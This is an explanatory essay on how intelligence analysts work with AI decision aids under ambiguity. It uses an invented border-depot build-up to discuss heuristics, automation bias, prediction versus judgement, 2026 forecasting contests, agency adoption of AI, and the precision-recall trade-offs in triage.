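# Human-machine teaming and ambiguity in intelligence analysis

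## Ambiguity, the analyst and the machine aid

Intelligence analysts turn reports, images, intercepted messages and public information into judgements that governments and military commanders can use. They have always had to work with material that is usually incomplete, sometimes false, and often consistent with more than one account of events. In what specialists call human-machine teaming, they now share the work with software that sorts incoming material, labels objects in photographs, summarises documents and sometimes proposes a conclusion. Its value to an intelligence service depends on whether analysts understand unclear situations better with the software than without it.

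The main reason for using the software is the volume of material. Reading everything now available would take millions of analysts, according to Dstl's *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), a guide from the British defence ministry's science laboratory. Speed is another reason. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, which helps to find and identify targets, to match with twenty people a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand in the Iraq war. Targeting is a narrower job than most analysis, though. Somebody can usually check whether an object in a photograph is a missile launcher, but it is much harder to check why the launcher has moved.

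A decision aid is software that selects, classifies, summarises, predicts or recommends while a person makes the judgement. A person and an aid working on the same task form a human-machine team. The team should be judged by its joint result, because even with an accurate aid it performs poorly if the user ignores the aid when it is right. Calling a person and a program a "team" stretches the word. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) uses teams of humans and animals as its starting model, but acknowledges that the analogy fails in places. The analogy is appealing because a dog handler cannot inspect how the dog detects explosives, but can still work with it after a lot of training.

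In an invented case, satellite images taken over two weeks show several dozen military vehicles, including tanks, fuel trucks and covered lorries, arriving at a depot near a disputed border. Radio traffic in the area has also gone up. The minister's office wants a judgement by morning from the analyst who covers the region, who can think of three explanations. The neighbouring army may be holding an exercise, preparing to attack, or faking attack preparations as a deception, perhaps to win concessions in a negotiation or to draw troops away from somewhere else. The analyst has a decision aid that sorts the images, labels the vehicles and classifies the activity as a whole, in this case as "attack preparation".

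### When evidence is ambiguous

Ambiguity exists when the same evidence supports two or more explanations without showing which is correct. The fuel trucks are ambiguous because an army needs fuel both to exercise and to attack, and anyone faking an attack would make sure that fuel trucks appeared in the photographs. *Ambiguity and therapy in risk management*, a paper on planning under risk, uses nearly the same definition (several plausible ways of making sense of a situation, which people may dispute) and argues that ambiguity is far more common than people in that field realize.

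Missing information is different from ambiguity. If cloud covered the eastern half of the depot on Tuesday, the analyst does not know what was there, and a clear image on Wednesday may fill the gap. Gaps often cause ambiguity, but filling them does not always resolve it. The clear image may only show more fuel trucks, and if every explanation predicts those, the analyst still cannot tell which explanation is correct.

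Ambiguity also differs from uncertainty about a well-defined event. "Will ground forces cross the border before the end of the month?" has a yes-or-no answer that everyone will know in time, and an analyst can put a probability on it. Over many such questions, a reviewer can check the analyst's calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated analyst gives a 70 per cent chance to each of a hundred events, about seventy of them should happen. The question of what the vehicles are for can't be handled this way until somebody has listed the candidate explanations. An analyst who has never thought of deception can split the probability between attack and exercise, and may then have assigned no probability to the true explanation.

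(Economists use the word in another sense. Since Daniel Ellsberg's work in 1961 on bets with unknown odds, "ambiguity" in economics has meant not knowing the probabilities, even where the possible outcomes are perfectly clear.)

### Puzzles and mysteries

More data can answer some questions in intelligence analysis but not others. *Risks and Riddles* (Smithsonian magazine, 2007), by Gregory Treverton, who had managed the production of National Intelligence Estimates as vice chairman of the US National Intelligence Council, calls the first kind puzzles and the second mysteries. A puzzle has an answer even if nobody has found it yet. The number of Soviet missiles was a puzzle, and the United States spent billions of dollars on satellites and other collection systems to solve puzzles like it. A mystery has no definitive answer, because many factors, known and unknown, will interact to determine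 the outcome. An analyst can only frame it by identifying the factors that matter and judging how they have interacted before. Puzzles are hard because information is missing, whereas mysteries often come with too much of it. For example, clues to the September 2001 plot lay among so many other threat scenarios that warnings from FBI agents went unexplored.

The depot raises questions of both kinds. The number and type of tanks is a puzzle that better images will settle. The purpose of the build-up is at least partly a mystery, because it depends on human intentions that may still be forming. The general on the spot may have orders to be ready while the president is waiting to see how the other side reacts before deciding, in which case there is no decision yet for images to reveal.

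Treverton's best-known example also shows where the distinction between puzzles and mysteries is weak. American intelligence treated the question of whether Saddam Hussein's Iraq had chemical or nuclear weapons as a puzzle, and got it wrong. Treverton suggests that treating it as a mystery might have turned analysts away from technical details and toward Saddam's thinking. They might then have asked whether he boasted of weapons he did not have because he feared his local enemies more than he feared the United States. That is a good question, but the matter was still a puzzle by Treverton's own definition, because the weapons either existed or they didn't. Solving it depended on understanding Saddam's motives for misleading people. This is also easier to see afterwards. Jack Davis, a veteran CIA analyst and teacher, made the general point that hindsight understates the ambiguity analysts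 faced at the time (Davis (2016), in *Why Bad Things Happen to Good Analysts*).

In his introduction to *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), by the CIA officer Richards Heuer, which analysts still read, Davis draws a related distinction between uncertainty inherent in complicated affairs and uncertainty an adversary induces through concealment and deception. Induced uncertainty makes the third explanation of the depot harder to deal with than the other two. A competent deceiver studies the signs that the other side's analysts look for and then supplies them, so a good deception would produce the same convincing signs as a real attack. But moving real tanks costs money and wears them out, so an army will skimp on the preparations it thinks nobody can see. An analyst who hopes to tell a deception from a real attack has to examine those less visible preparations.

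In one respect, the depot is an old-fashioned and fairly easy problem. In his 2011 foreword to David Moore's book *Sensemaking*, partly reprinted in *Review of Sensemaking* (2022), Treverton observed that the mysteries of the Cold War at least had some shape, because analysts could use theory and experience of missile building, and the history of Soviet programmes, to work out where to look. Transnational threats such as terrorism offer much less of that guidance. Armies have doctrines and habits, and border depots have a history, which helps analysts and gives a machine-learning model something to learn from.

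### Ambiguity and rigour

For *In the Face of Ambiguity*, Wolfberg (2023) interviewed 26 American analysts who work from imagery. They produce foundational military intelligence, which supports targeting and keeps commanders informed about an adversary. Their customers expect precise, accurate products, but the analysts met ambiguity throughout their work. Wolfberg studied how they cope with it while they are still struggling with the data, whereas most research on analytic quality looks at finished reports.

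He describes the experience in three steps. Analysts first meet a source of ambiguity, which may lie in the individual, in the organisation, or in a dilemma that the organisation creates and the individual has to navigate. They then run into personal, organisational or societal barriers that divert them from dealing with it. Finally, they take their own actions to get past the barriers, and sometimes they succeed. At the depot, the source might be a demand for an immediate and certain answer. The barrier might be a supervisor who does not want to reopen last week's assessment, and the action might be a telephone call to a colleague who remembers the last four exercises there.

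The middle step is the useful part of the model because recognizing that evidence is ambiguous does little to help an analyst if something in the office prevents them from acting on it. Wolfberg also found that the barriers produce social and emotional responses, and he warns that a remedy for a cognitive problem may backfire when the problem is emotional or social. This matters to anyone buying a decision aid, since a better image classifier does not help an analyst who is afraid of contradicting a superior.

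Wolfberg also draws a stronger claim from the interviews, on thinner evidence: ambiguity and rigour are "polar opposites", and unresolved ambiguity puts the analyst in an untenable position. Twenty-six people's descriptions of their own work can reveal what kinds of ambiguity exist and how it feels to face them, but measuring how far ambiguity lowers the quality of analysis would need some independent measure of quality. The claim also depends a good deal on his definition of rigour as "a process employing thoroughness, precision, or exactness". If rigour is exactness, anything inexact must count against it, but thoroughness is compatible with ambiguity. Suppose the depot analyst checks every image and every intercept and finds that exercise and attack account for them equally well. That analyst has been rigorous in concluding that the evidence is ambiguous.

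Wolfberg himself notes that rigour has no settled definition. Hunt Lab's *Expert Panel Synthesis (WIP)*, a set of working notes, records that the word means different things to different analysts and that the right amount of rigour depends on the situation. The American directive on analytic standards does not define rigour either, but its nine standards include explaining the uncertainties behind major judgements and analysing alternatives, which suggests that a rigorous product can still contain ambiguity.

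Several writers hold that some ambiguity is real and that analysts should preserve it. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2012), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence*, argue that intelligence estimates should aim to assess uncertainty, because eliminating it is often impossible. Cappellaro, Compagni and Vaara (2023), in *Ambiguity in Organization Theory*, review a long line of work that treats ambiguity as inherent in how organisations make decisions. Davis, in the introduction to Heuer's book, wanted intelligence leaders to regard statements such as "We do not know" as "badges of sound analysis".

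Reporting ambiguity can become an excuse for avoiding judgement. Heuer points out that analysts may be tempted to describe the situation, list the alternatives and let the reader choose. An analyst who reports that the depot evidence is ambiguous should still give the minister an opinion about which explanation is more likely, and some idea of what new evidence would distinguish them. Wolfberg's position is strongest for the work his interviewees do, because target locations need to be unambiguous. The tank count at the depot should be as exact as the images permit, but a definite answer about the depot's purpose may go beyond the evidence.

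### Judging with limited time and attention

Keeping three explanations under consideration at once is hard, and people have a limited capacity for it. In the 1950s the American social scientist Herbert Simon based a theory of choice on this limit. His theory of bounded rationality describes how people with limited time, information and computing power build a simplified model of the world and behave sensibly within it, whereas economists had pictured a decision-maker who compares every option and takes the best. People often "satisfice", Simon's blend of "satisfy" and "suffice", which means they stop at the first acceptable option. In his 1978 Nobel lecture, Simon said that people can satisfice by finding either the best option in a simplified world or a good enough option in a more realistic one.

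Satisficing makes the order of options important. If the depot analyst tries attack first and it fits the images well enough, the analyst stops searching before considering deception. An analyst who started with exercise might stop there just as readily on the same evidence. When a decision aid has already displayed "attack preparation", the analyst will probably try that explanation first.

The rules people use to search and stop are heuristics, mental shortcuts that save effort but are right only in some settings. Psychologists have interpreted them in two ways. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose experiments began to appear in the early 1970s, used heuristics mainly to explain error. In one experiment, they showed people short personality sketches and asked how likely it was that each described an engineer. They told one group that the sketches came from a pool of 70 engineers and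 30 lawyers, and told another group the reverse. The two groups' answers should have differed greatly but were almost the same, because people judged by how closely each sketch resembled their idea of an engineer and neglected the base rate, which is how common something is before one considers the evidence in hand. The depot analyst can make the same mistake by focusing on how closely the vehicles' activity resembles the opening of an invasion and neglecting how often vehicles have gathered at that depot without one.

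Gerd Gigerenzer, a German psychologist, sees many of the same shortcuts as fitting responses to limited information, and he judges a heuristic by whether it suits its environment. He and Daniel Goldstein asked American and German students which city has more inhabitants, San Diego or San Antonio. All of the Germans answered correctly, compared with 62 per cent of the Americans, though the Germans knew far less about either city. Many of them had heard only of San Diego and picked the name they recognised. The shortcut works because large cities get talked about more than small ones, but it would fail for towns famous for something other than their size.

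Both camps think people need mental shortcuts, but they judge those shortcuts by different standards. Kahneman and Tversky compared judgements with the rules of probability, or with an answer that the experimenter knew. Gigerenzer counts how often a shortcut succeeds in a particular environment. For intelligence work, much therefore depends on the analyst's environment and on whether anyone ever learns the right answer.

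Dstl leans toward the defenders of intuition. It draws on research into firefighters, surgeons and racing drivers, who recognise a situation as like one they have met before, imagine how a response would play out, and act without comparing options. It objects that talk of bias assumes a known truth, which military intelligence often lacks. It gives the example of a sailor looking for a secret beach, whose boss tells him after the landing that it was in the wrong place and recommends more sleep and better glasses. The sailor still does not know where the beach is. This is a fair objection to some advice about bias, but the lack of a known truth also weakens the case for intuition, because instinct is hard to train without prompt feedback. A firefighter finds out within minutes whether the fire is going out, but an analyst may wait months to learn what a group of vehicles was for, or never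 learn.

Heuer brought this psychology to analysts in articles he wrote for the CIA between 1978 and 1986 and later collected in his book, which contains both readings of heuristics. He considers preconceptions necessary, because nobody could cope with the volume of material without expectations about what matters and what is related. Those expectations let analysts finish their work on time during the long periods when the world behaves as usual, but they cause trouble when it doesn't. Heuer grants that experienced analysts have something in common with chess masters, who see patterns that others miss. Unlike the rules of chess, however, governments and alliances change, and the analysts who know the most then have the most to unlearn.

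To show how early impressions persist, Heuer describes an experiment in which Jerome Bruner and Mary Potter projected photographs of ordinary things, such as a dog on grass, badly out of focus and slowly sharpened them. People who started with a very blurred image needed a clearer picture to recognise the subject than people who started with a less blurred one, and longer exposure to the blur made recognition harder. Heuer infers that an analyst who follows a problem from the start, when information is unclear, may be at a disadvantage against someone who first sees it when better information has come in. He presents this inference as conditional, and looking at slides is quite different from following an army for weeks, but the pattern is plausible. An analyst who labels the first poor image of a depot "exercise" will find that each new lorry, considered on its own, fits that label.

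The result is premature closure, which means settling on one explanation before ruling out the others. Working conditions encourage this. Customers most want interpretation in the two or three days after an event, when analysts have the least information, and once an analyst has written down a view, the whole organisation has a stake in it. Heuer thought that most analysis proceeds by something close to satisficing, or accepting the first explanation that seems good enough, though he based this on his own experience and conversations with colleagues rather than on measurement.

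Collecting more information, the natural response to ambiguity, often helps less than expected. Heuer cites research in which physicians who stressed thorough data collection diagnosed less accurately than those who formed hypotheses and tested them. Evidence is useful when it discriminates between hypotheses. A high temperature shows that a patient is ill but gives little indication of which illness it is. Statisticians express this idea as a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. The ratio for the fuel trucks is close to one for any two explanations, so they hardly help the analyst choose between them. Heuer's remedy is a procedure called analysis of competing hypotheses, which requires analysts to check whether each piece of evidence discriminates.

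### Models that users cannot see into

A decision aid has its own limits. It may rely on an opaque model, which is a machine-learning model whose user cannot see which evidence or reasoning produced an output. An analyst who sees the label "attack preparation" cannot tell whether it was based on the tanks, the radio traffic or incidental lighting in the photographs.

*How the Machine "Thinks"*, a 2016 paper by the sociologist Jenna Burrell, distinguishes three reasons why users may not understand how a model reaches its results. They need different remedies, and an agency that confuses them will spend money on the wrong one. The first is secrecy. The company that built the depot model may treat its design and training data as commercial property, or another agency may have classified them, and disclosure would solve the problem. The second is lack of training. Everything about the model may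 be open to inspection, but an analyst who has never learned to read a confidence score or computer code would still need a course or a specialist's help. The third is complexity, which is harder to overcome. A modern image model combines millions of numerical settings that its training process adjusted automatically. Even its own engineers, with full access, may be unable to explain in ordinary terms why it classed one depot as threatening and another as harmless, so disclosure would do little to help.

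People's reasoning is partly hidden too. Heuer starts from the finding that most of what happens in the mind never reaches consciousness, and Dstl compares the knowledge in an AI system to an expert's, which is certainly there but hard to get at. Still, an analyst can question a colleague who thinks the vehicles mean war. The colleague's answers may be partly rationalisation, but unlike a bare label from a model, they give the analyst assumptions to check and a sense of which evidence the colleague has overlooked.

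### Relying on the machine too much or too little

An analyst who cannot see the reasons for an output has to decide how far to rely on it, and may rely on it too much or too little. Automation bias means relying on an automated aid more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn and colleagues describe users who accept the aid's recommendation instead of searching for information themselves, and who in severe cases follow it despite contrary evidence. Researchers divide the resulting mistakes into omission errors and commission errors. An omission error is missing something because the aid did not point it out. For example, the depot model might fail to flag a row of bridging vehicles under camouflage nets, and the analyst, who would once have checked the whole image, misses them by looking only at what the model has marked. A commission error is acting on an aid's wrong advice, as the analyst would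 by reporting an imminent attack because of the label when the army is on exercise.

Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, means rejecting an automated aid's advice more than its accuracy warrants. It gets less official attention. Kahn and colleagues note that an international declaration on military AI, endorsed by nearly 60 countries, urges states to train personnel to reduce automation bias. They see a reason for this emphasis, because AI errors tend to be plausible falsehoods rather than obvious breakdowns, but they think aversion can do equal harm. Their example is the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected its output.

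This may not have been aversion in the strict sense. Kahn and colleagues themselves mention the crew's extreme stress, and the US Navy's investigation suggested that crew members had unconsciously fitted the data to the attack they expected. People who misread a screen because they are sure of what it must show do not necessarily distrust the machine. This looks more like the case of the blurred photographs. In a real incident, it can be very hard to tell excessive distrust from an ordinary closed mind, which is one reason researchers turned to controlled experiments on how people take advice from machines.

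The goal is appropriate reliance, which means following the aid when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. This is easy to score for an image label, because somebody can eventually inspect the vehicle. Suppose instead that the depot analyst overrules the model and reports an exercise, and the vehicles drive away three weeks later. The analyst will probably take this as a success, but the activity could have been an exercise, a deception that had served its purpose, or an attack that somebody called off.

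## Deciding which questions a machine can help with

The depot analyst has to say what the vehicles are for. That question is too large to give to a decision aid whole, but it contains smaller questions, and an aid may be excellent at one and useless at another. The analyst can find these by listing what somebody would need to know to reach an answer: what is at the depot, how this build-up compares with earlier ones, what the intercepts and agents' reports add, and which facts are likely under one explanation and unlikely under the others. Whether troops will cross the border this month is a separate question, since an army can prepare an attack and never launch it.

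Before delegating any of these, the analyst should ask whether past cases with known answers exist. A classifier like the depot model learns from such cases, and the agency needs them to measure how often any aid is wrong. The depot question might divide like this:

| Part of the question | Past cases with known answers | A sensible division of work |
|---|---|---|
| How many vehicles are there, and of what type? | Thousands of labelled images | The aid counts; the analyst checks a sample and anything odd |
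| Is this more activity than usual? | Years of images of the same depot | The aid compares; the analyst decides which years are comparable |
| What do the intercepts and reports contain? | Many translated texts | The aid translates and groups; the analyst reads the important originals |
| Will troops cross the border this month? | Few here, more on other borders | The aid and the analyst each make a forecast, then compare |
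| What is the build-up for? | Very few, some with wrong labels | The analyst decides; the aid suggests explanations |
| Which mistake would be worse? | None | The minister decides, with the analyst's advice |

### What an aid can do about each source of ambiguity

The division of work between analyst and machine also depends on why the evidence is ambiguous. Sometimes there is too much of it. An aid can translate thousands of intercepts, remove duplicates and put the likely relevant ones at the top. It learns what is relevant from examples of what analysts found useful before, so its rankings reflect those analysts' interests. If they always pulled out reports about tanks and fuel, the aid will rank a change in the railway timetable low, and the current analyst may never see it. Sorting also doesn't help with evidence that fits competing explanations equally well, such as the fuel trucks.

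When images are poor, an aid can compare a new one with hundreds of earlier ones and pick out shapes that a tired person would miss. It needs labelled images from the same kind of sensor, in similar weather and from similar angles, including images of vehicles under nets and covers. A model trained on summer photographs may do badly in snow, and its confidence scores may not reflect this. Software that sharpens images can add plausible detail that the camera never recorded, so the analyst may see a crisp picture of a lorry without having any more information than before.

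Reports can also conflict. For example, an agent may claim that the troops have orders to attack, while an intercepted call mentions the date they go home. An aid can set the claims side by side and trace where each came from, which is valuable when five apparently separate reports all repeat one agent's rumour. To do this, it needs records of where each report came from and how often each source has been right, but many sources have too few checked reports for a meaningful score. A language model summarising two incompatible reports may also blend them into a single fluent account, which hides the ambiguity from the reader.

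Having too few past cases is a harder problem. Suppose the archive holds 40 build-ups at this depot, of which 38 were exercises and two came before attacks. A model that always answered "exercise" would be right 95 per cent of the time but miss both attacks. Developers can add cases from other borders or from simulations, but the model then learns the habits of other armies or the assumptions of the people who wrote the simulation. An aid can still help by showing the analyst the base rate of attacks, two in 40, which is easy to neglect.

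An adversary who deceives makes the archive unreliable. An aid can look for inconsistencies across many sensors, such as tanks without field hospitals or vehicles that give off no heat at night. But to learn what deception generally looks like, it needs confirmed examples, and a deception that worked may be filed as an exercise or a cancelled attack. The training data will therefore contain mostly deceptions that failed. An adversary who finds out which signs the model responds to can also supply them. Agents' reports can be deceptive too, and *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that fabricators, people who pass on invented intelligence, may also use AI.

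Sometimes the question itself is ambiguous. A minister who asks "What is going on at the depot?" may want to know whether the country is in danger, whether to send troops, or what to tell parliament tomorrow. A language model can propose sharper versions of the question in seconds, but it needs information about what the minister is deciding. That is rarely in any dataset, so calling the minister's office would help more than using a better model. A classifier can't propose new versions at all, because its designers settled the possible answers when they built it. If they gave it the labels "exercise" and "attack preparation", it will output one of those two even when there is strong evidence of deception.

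### Prediction and judgement

The best-known argument for dividing work between people and machines comes from the 2018 book *Prediction Machines*, by the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb. They treat machine learning as a fall in the price of prediction. They define prediction as using information one has to produce information one doesn't have, so labelling a blurred shape as a tank counts, even though it is about the present. When something becomes cheaper, people use more of it, and whatever they use alongside it becomes more valuable. For prediction, that means data and judgement, where judgement is working out what each possible outcome is worth.

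Suppose a government is deciding whether to move a reserve brigade to the border. It judges the loss from an attack without the brigade there to be 20 times the burden of moving it, and the brigade would prevent all of that loss. If *p* is the probability of attack, the move is worth making when 20 × *p* is greater than 1, or when *p* is above 5 per cent. A machine can estimate *p*, but the figure of 20 depends on what the government cares about and cannot be found in satellite images. That figure also determines which predictions are worth obtaining. A forecast that rises from 3 to 8 per cent should change the minister's decision because it crosses the threshold, but a rise from 30 to 40 per cent should not.

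Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay, who studies international security, applied the argument to war in *Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022). Georgia Tech's summary of their article lists four parts of a decision: data, prediction, judgement and action. Commercial firms often have plenty of data and a clear idea of what they want, but armies at war may have neither. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect military organisations to grow more complex as they try to supply what is missing, and they expect enemies to attack the data and judgement that the machines depend on. They conclude that reliance on AI will make people more important in war. The subtitle of *Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) describes human judgement as both an organisational strength and a strategic liability.

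Intelligence analysts and economists use the word "judgement" differently. When an analyst writes "we judge that this is an exercise", an economist would call that a prediction. Judgement in the economists' sense includes deciding how much a false alarm matters, which is the minister's job. Taken literally, "machines predict and people judge" would give the machine most of what analysts produce and leave the minister's role unchanged.

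The analyst would still have to decide which predictions are worth making and whether the data are fit for them. *Quiet Cognitive Coup of GenAI* (2026), published in the CIA's journal in June, goes further. It treats forming hypotheses, adjudicating between interpretations and surfacing dissent as the core of analysts' work, and claims that AI cannot think and that language models cannot generate new knowledge. Its support for this is the output a language model gives when asked, which is weak evidence, and AI systems have since solved important open problems in mathematics. A better reason to keep people in charge of the hypotheses is that an agency has few settled cases against which to check a machine's choice of them.

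The economists also use Donald Rumsfeld's categories to set limits on prediction, as The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Prediction Machines* explains. They place AI's "sweet spot" among the known knowns, where data are rich and people have good reason for confidence. AI is poorly suited to known unknowns, such as rare events with few precedents. The economists add a category of "unknown knowns", in which a model gives a confident answer from a pattern whose cause it doesn't capture. For example, if build-ups at the depot have always meant exercises because one cautious general commanded there, the pattern will fail when the general retires.

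### Forecasting contests in 2026

Recent forecasting contests test how far those limits still hold. Metaculus (2026), an online forecasting platform, runs a seasonal Cup with new topical questions each week, open to people and bots. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that bots built on general-purpose models placed respectably in earlier Cups, coming 37th of 551 in summer 2025, 23rd of 539 that autumn and 33rd of 1,130 in spring 2026. AI systems took the top two places in the summer 2026 Cup, the news agency AFP reported that October in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. No AI had won before, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

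The result changed at least one sceptic's mind. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, recalls writing a year earlier that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, and now thinks they are close. (He works with an AI forecasting company, so he has an interest in the matter, though he had a reputation to lose as well.)

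In a separate comparison, bots and professional forecasters performed about equally well. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than nine times in ten. The bots had trailed by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. However, four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points, so an agency can't assume that a forecasting bot it buys will be among the best.

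These results support the claim that good predictions now cost little to produce. They also cover cases the economists did not allow for, because many contest questions concern one-off events. *FutureEval Spring Results* gives a typical example, which asked whether OpenAI would file to sell shares to the public before a certain date. The bots have no large set of earlier OpenAI filings to learn from. They reason from general knowledge and the news, much as a person would, so a shortage of past cases is a weaker objection to using an aid than it was in 2018. The depot analyst should want such a system's forecast on whether troops will cross the border this month.

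It is harder to say how much weight to give it, because the contests leave out much of what makes intelligence work difficult. They use public information, whereas intelligence services exist largely to obtain secret information. An agency could give a bot its secret reporting, but the public scores are little guide to how well the bot would weigh unreliable sources against each other, such as an agent with a grudge and a half-heard telephone call. Bots may also rely on other people's forecasts. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a near-tie between the two in July 2026, but that benchmark shows forecasters the current market price on some of its questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, found that none of the 527 forecasters tested on ForecastBench, human or machine, demonstrably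 beat the price they were shown. A bot asked about the intentions of the general at the depot would have no public market price to use.

These contests also involve little deception. Tesla does not set up decoys outside its factories to mislead people forecasting its deliveries, but the neighbouring army may well use them to mislead analysts. And in every contest, somebody has already written the question and decided what will count as an answer. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that benchmark questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, are nothing like the novel, thinly documented problems that decision-makers bring to it. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in saying this, but it's right about the questions. A bot's forecast of a 12 per cent chance of attack, however well calibrated, does not alert analysts to a possible bluff. The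 bot might suggest one if asked for alternative explanations, but these contests don't score that skill.

Ministers also ask what will happen if they act. Drawing on conversations at the Forecasting Research Institute, Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions in a test about a year earlier. The experts he spoke to thought the systems had improved but were still behind the best human forecasters. Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. Governments reinforce borders when they fear an attack, so reinforcement and attack will often occur together in the historical record, and a forecast based on that record could make reinforcement look dangerous when it deters. Alexander also finds that both human and machine forecasters underestimate AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, the top forecasters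 of both kinds gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems in mathematics that year, and it solved one in September. One surprise proves little about a 5 per cent forecast, but putting people and machines in a team won't help where both err in the same direction.

### What agencies delegate now

Intelligence is a form of delegation even without machines. *AI and Expertise*, an essay in the September 2026 issue of the CIA's journal by a counterintelligence analyst using the pen name Martin, describes decision-makers as delegating their senses and their sense-making to an intelligence service. A minister can't watch the depot or read the intercepts, so the service does both. An analyst who uses a decision aid delegates part of that job again, so the minister relies on something that neither of them can fully check.

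Most documented uses involve sensing rather than sense-making. Brown's *The Incalculable Element* (2024) recounts that, before the present generation of language models, American agencies used machine learning mainly to mine data from technical collection and to spot irregularities in overhead surveillance. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It* describes the National Security Agency using AI for translation and speaker identification in more than 90 languages. The CIA's OSIRIS platform summarises open sources and answers questions through a chatbot. Ewbank (2024), who used to run the CIA's digital innovation directorate, stresses that it does not produce analytic products. But a summary still shapes what the analyst notices, so the line between sensing and sense-making is less firm than that suggests. The agencies also share a catalogue of models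 and training data on their classified network. According to AFCEA, a defence electronics association, it records how developers built each model and when people should use it. An analyst can look there to find out whether the depot model's training data included snow.

In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, disclosed that the agency had used AI to create what Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes as its first report without human involvement. *CIA Moves to Embed AI Across Intelligence Workflows* calls the same report both "autonomous" and "generated with AI assistance", which mean different things. Either way, the disclosure shows that a machine can produce a report, but not that the report was any good or that analysts now work this way.

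The rest of Ellis's announcement is a plan to build "AI co-workers" into all the agency's analytic platforms within two years. They would draft assessments and identify patterns, and officers would keep the final judgement. Two other proposals go further, though neither is evidence of what analysts do today. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, also in the September 2026 issue, the former senior CIA analyst Schlickenmaier sets out six forms of software-defined intelligence, proposes investments and policy changes to bring them about, and warns that the agencies risk becoming obsolete without change. *Emergent Intelligence* (2025) proposes a system that would collect, analyse and disseminate intelligence simultaneously, partly using technology that does not yet exist.

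Senior CIA officials differ in emphasis. *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency's director, John Ratcliffe, says it cannot wait for a risk-free approach because none exists. In GovCIO Media's *CIA's Future Relies on Human-AI Collaboration, CAIO Says*, Lakshmi Raman, the agency's chief AI officer, accepts that AI speeds up processing but asks who is taking on the risk and making the decisions, and answers that people are. Whether that is true at the depot will depend on more than who signs the assessment. An analyst who receives a finished draft at midnight, arguing for attack, can change the conclusion only by finding the time to go back to the material it is based on.

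## Letting a machine choose what the analyst reads

Before the depot analyst reads anything, software has usually selected some of the day's images and reports and sent the rest to storage. Agencies want software to do more of this sorting. The National Security Agency's cybersecurity chief expects AI to be "much faster" at tasks that now take days or weeks (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*).

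Analysts miss things without such software too. For *Preliminary Perspectives on Information Passing in the Intelligence Community*, Block, Bookner and colleagues (2023) interviewed analysts with six months to 26 years of experience, who said repeatedly that there was too much to read. Many finished reports "die" in databases because the people who need them never see a notification, and analysts often hear of a report only when a colleague phones. These preliminary findings suggest that what an unaided analyst reads depends a good deal on who the analyst knows.

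Suppose a freight booking would change the depot analyst's mind. The neighbouring army's transport office has reserved railway wagons to take the tanks home on the 28th, and a scan of the form has arrived with thousands of other documents. An army that is on exercise or bluffing would make such a booking, but an army about to attack has little reason to, unless it expects the booking to be read and wants to mislead the reader. So the form, unlike the fuel trucks, helps the analyst choose between explanations. It can be lost at any of four steps before the analyst reads it.

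The first step is triage, in which software scores each new item by how likely it is to matter and puts those above a threshold in an analyst's queue. Few of the items that earlier analysts found useful were freight bookings, so a new one scores low and goes to storage.

The analyst can still find the booking form by searching. A search engine compares the query with the stored documents, by their words or by a numerical representation of their meaning, and lists the closest matches first. If the analyst types "attack preparations", documents about that topic come first, and the booking form might be on the ninth page of results.

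A recommender needs no query. It uses what the analyst and similar users have opened before to predict which new documents the analyst will open. If nobody on the team has ever opened a freight document, the recommender has no basis for ranking a new one highly.

Finally, a language model condenses the selected documents into a page or two. If those documents include the booking, it is one line among hundreds, and the model may omit it or reduce it to "routine rail movements continue".

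These steps can catch each other's misses, since a search may recover something that triage sent to storage. But they can only do this if they miss different items. Every step misses the booking because it doesn't resemble what analysts have wanted before.

### Precision, recall and the threshold

Failures are easiest to measure in image triage, because a person can check whether a picture shows the target. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, and recall is the share of targets that produce an alert.

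precision = true alerts ÷ all alerts

recall = true alerts ÷ all targets present

Say 100,000 images arrive each day and 20 of them show a mobile missile launcher. A detector scores every image and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. Its false-alarm rate is the share of images without a launcher that trigger an alert anyway. The same detector gives very different results at two thresholds:

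| | Lower threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 60% |
| False-alarm rate | 1% | 0.05% |
| True alerts | 18 | 12 |
| False alerts | about 1,000 | about 50 |
| Precision | about 1.8% | about 19% |
| Launchers nobody will look at | 2 | 8 |

A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent on 99,980 empty images produces about 1,000 false alerts, far more than the 18 correct ones. The cause is again the low base rate of launchers. If the manufacturer had tested the same detector on equal numbers of images with and without launchers, it would have measured a precision of about 99 per cent, so an agency should ask what share of the test images contained launchers whenever a brochure quotes a precision figure. Overall accuracy is even less useful, since a detector that never raised an alert would score about 99.98 per cent.

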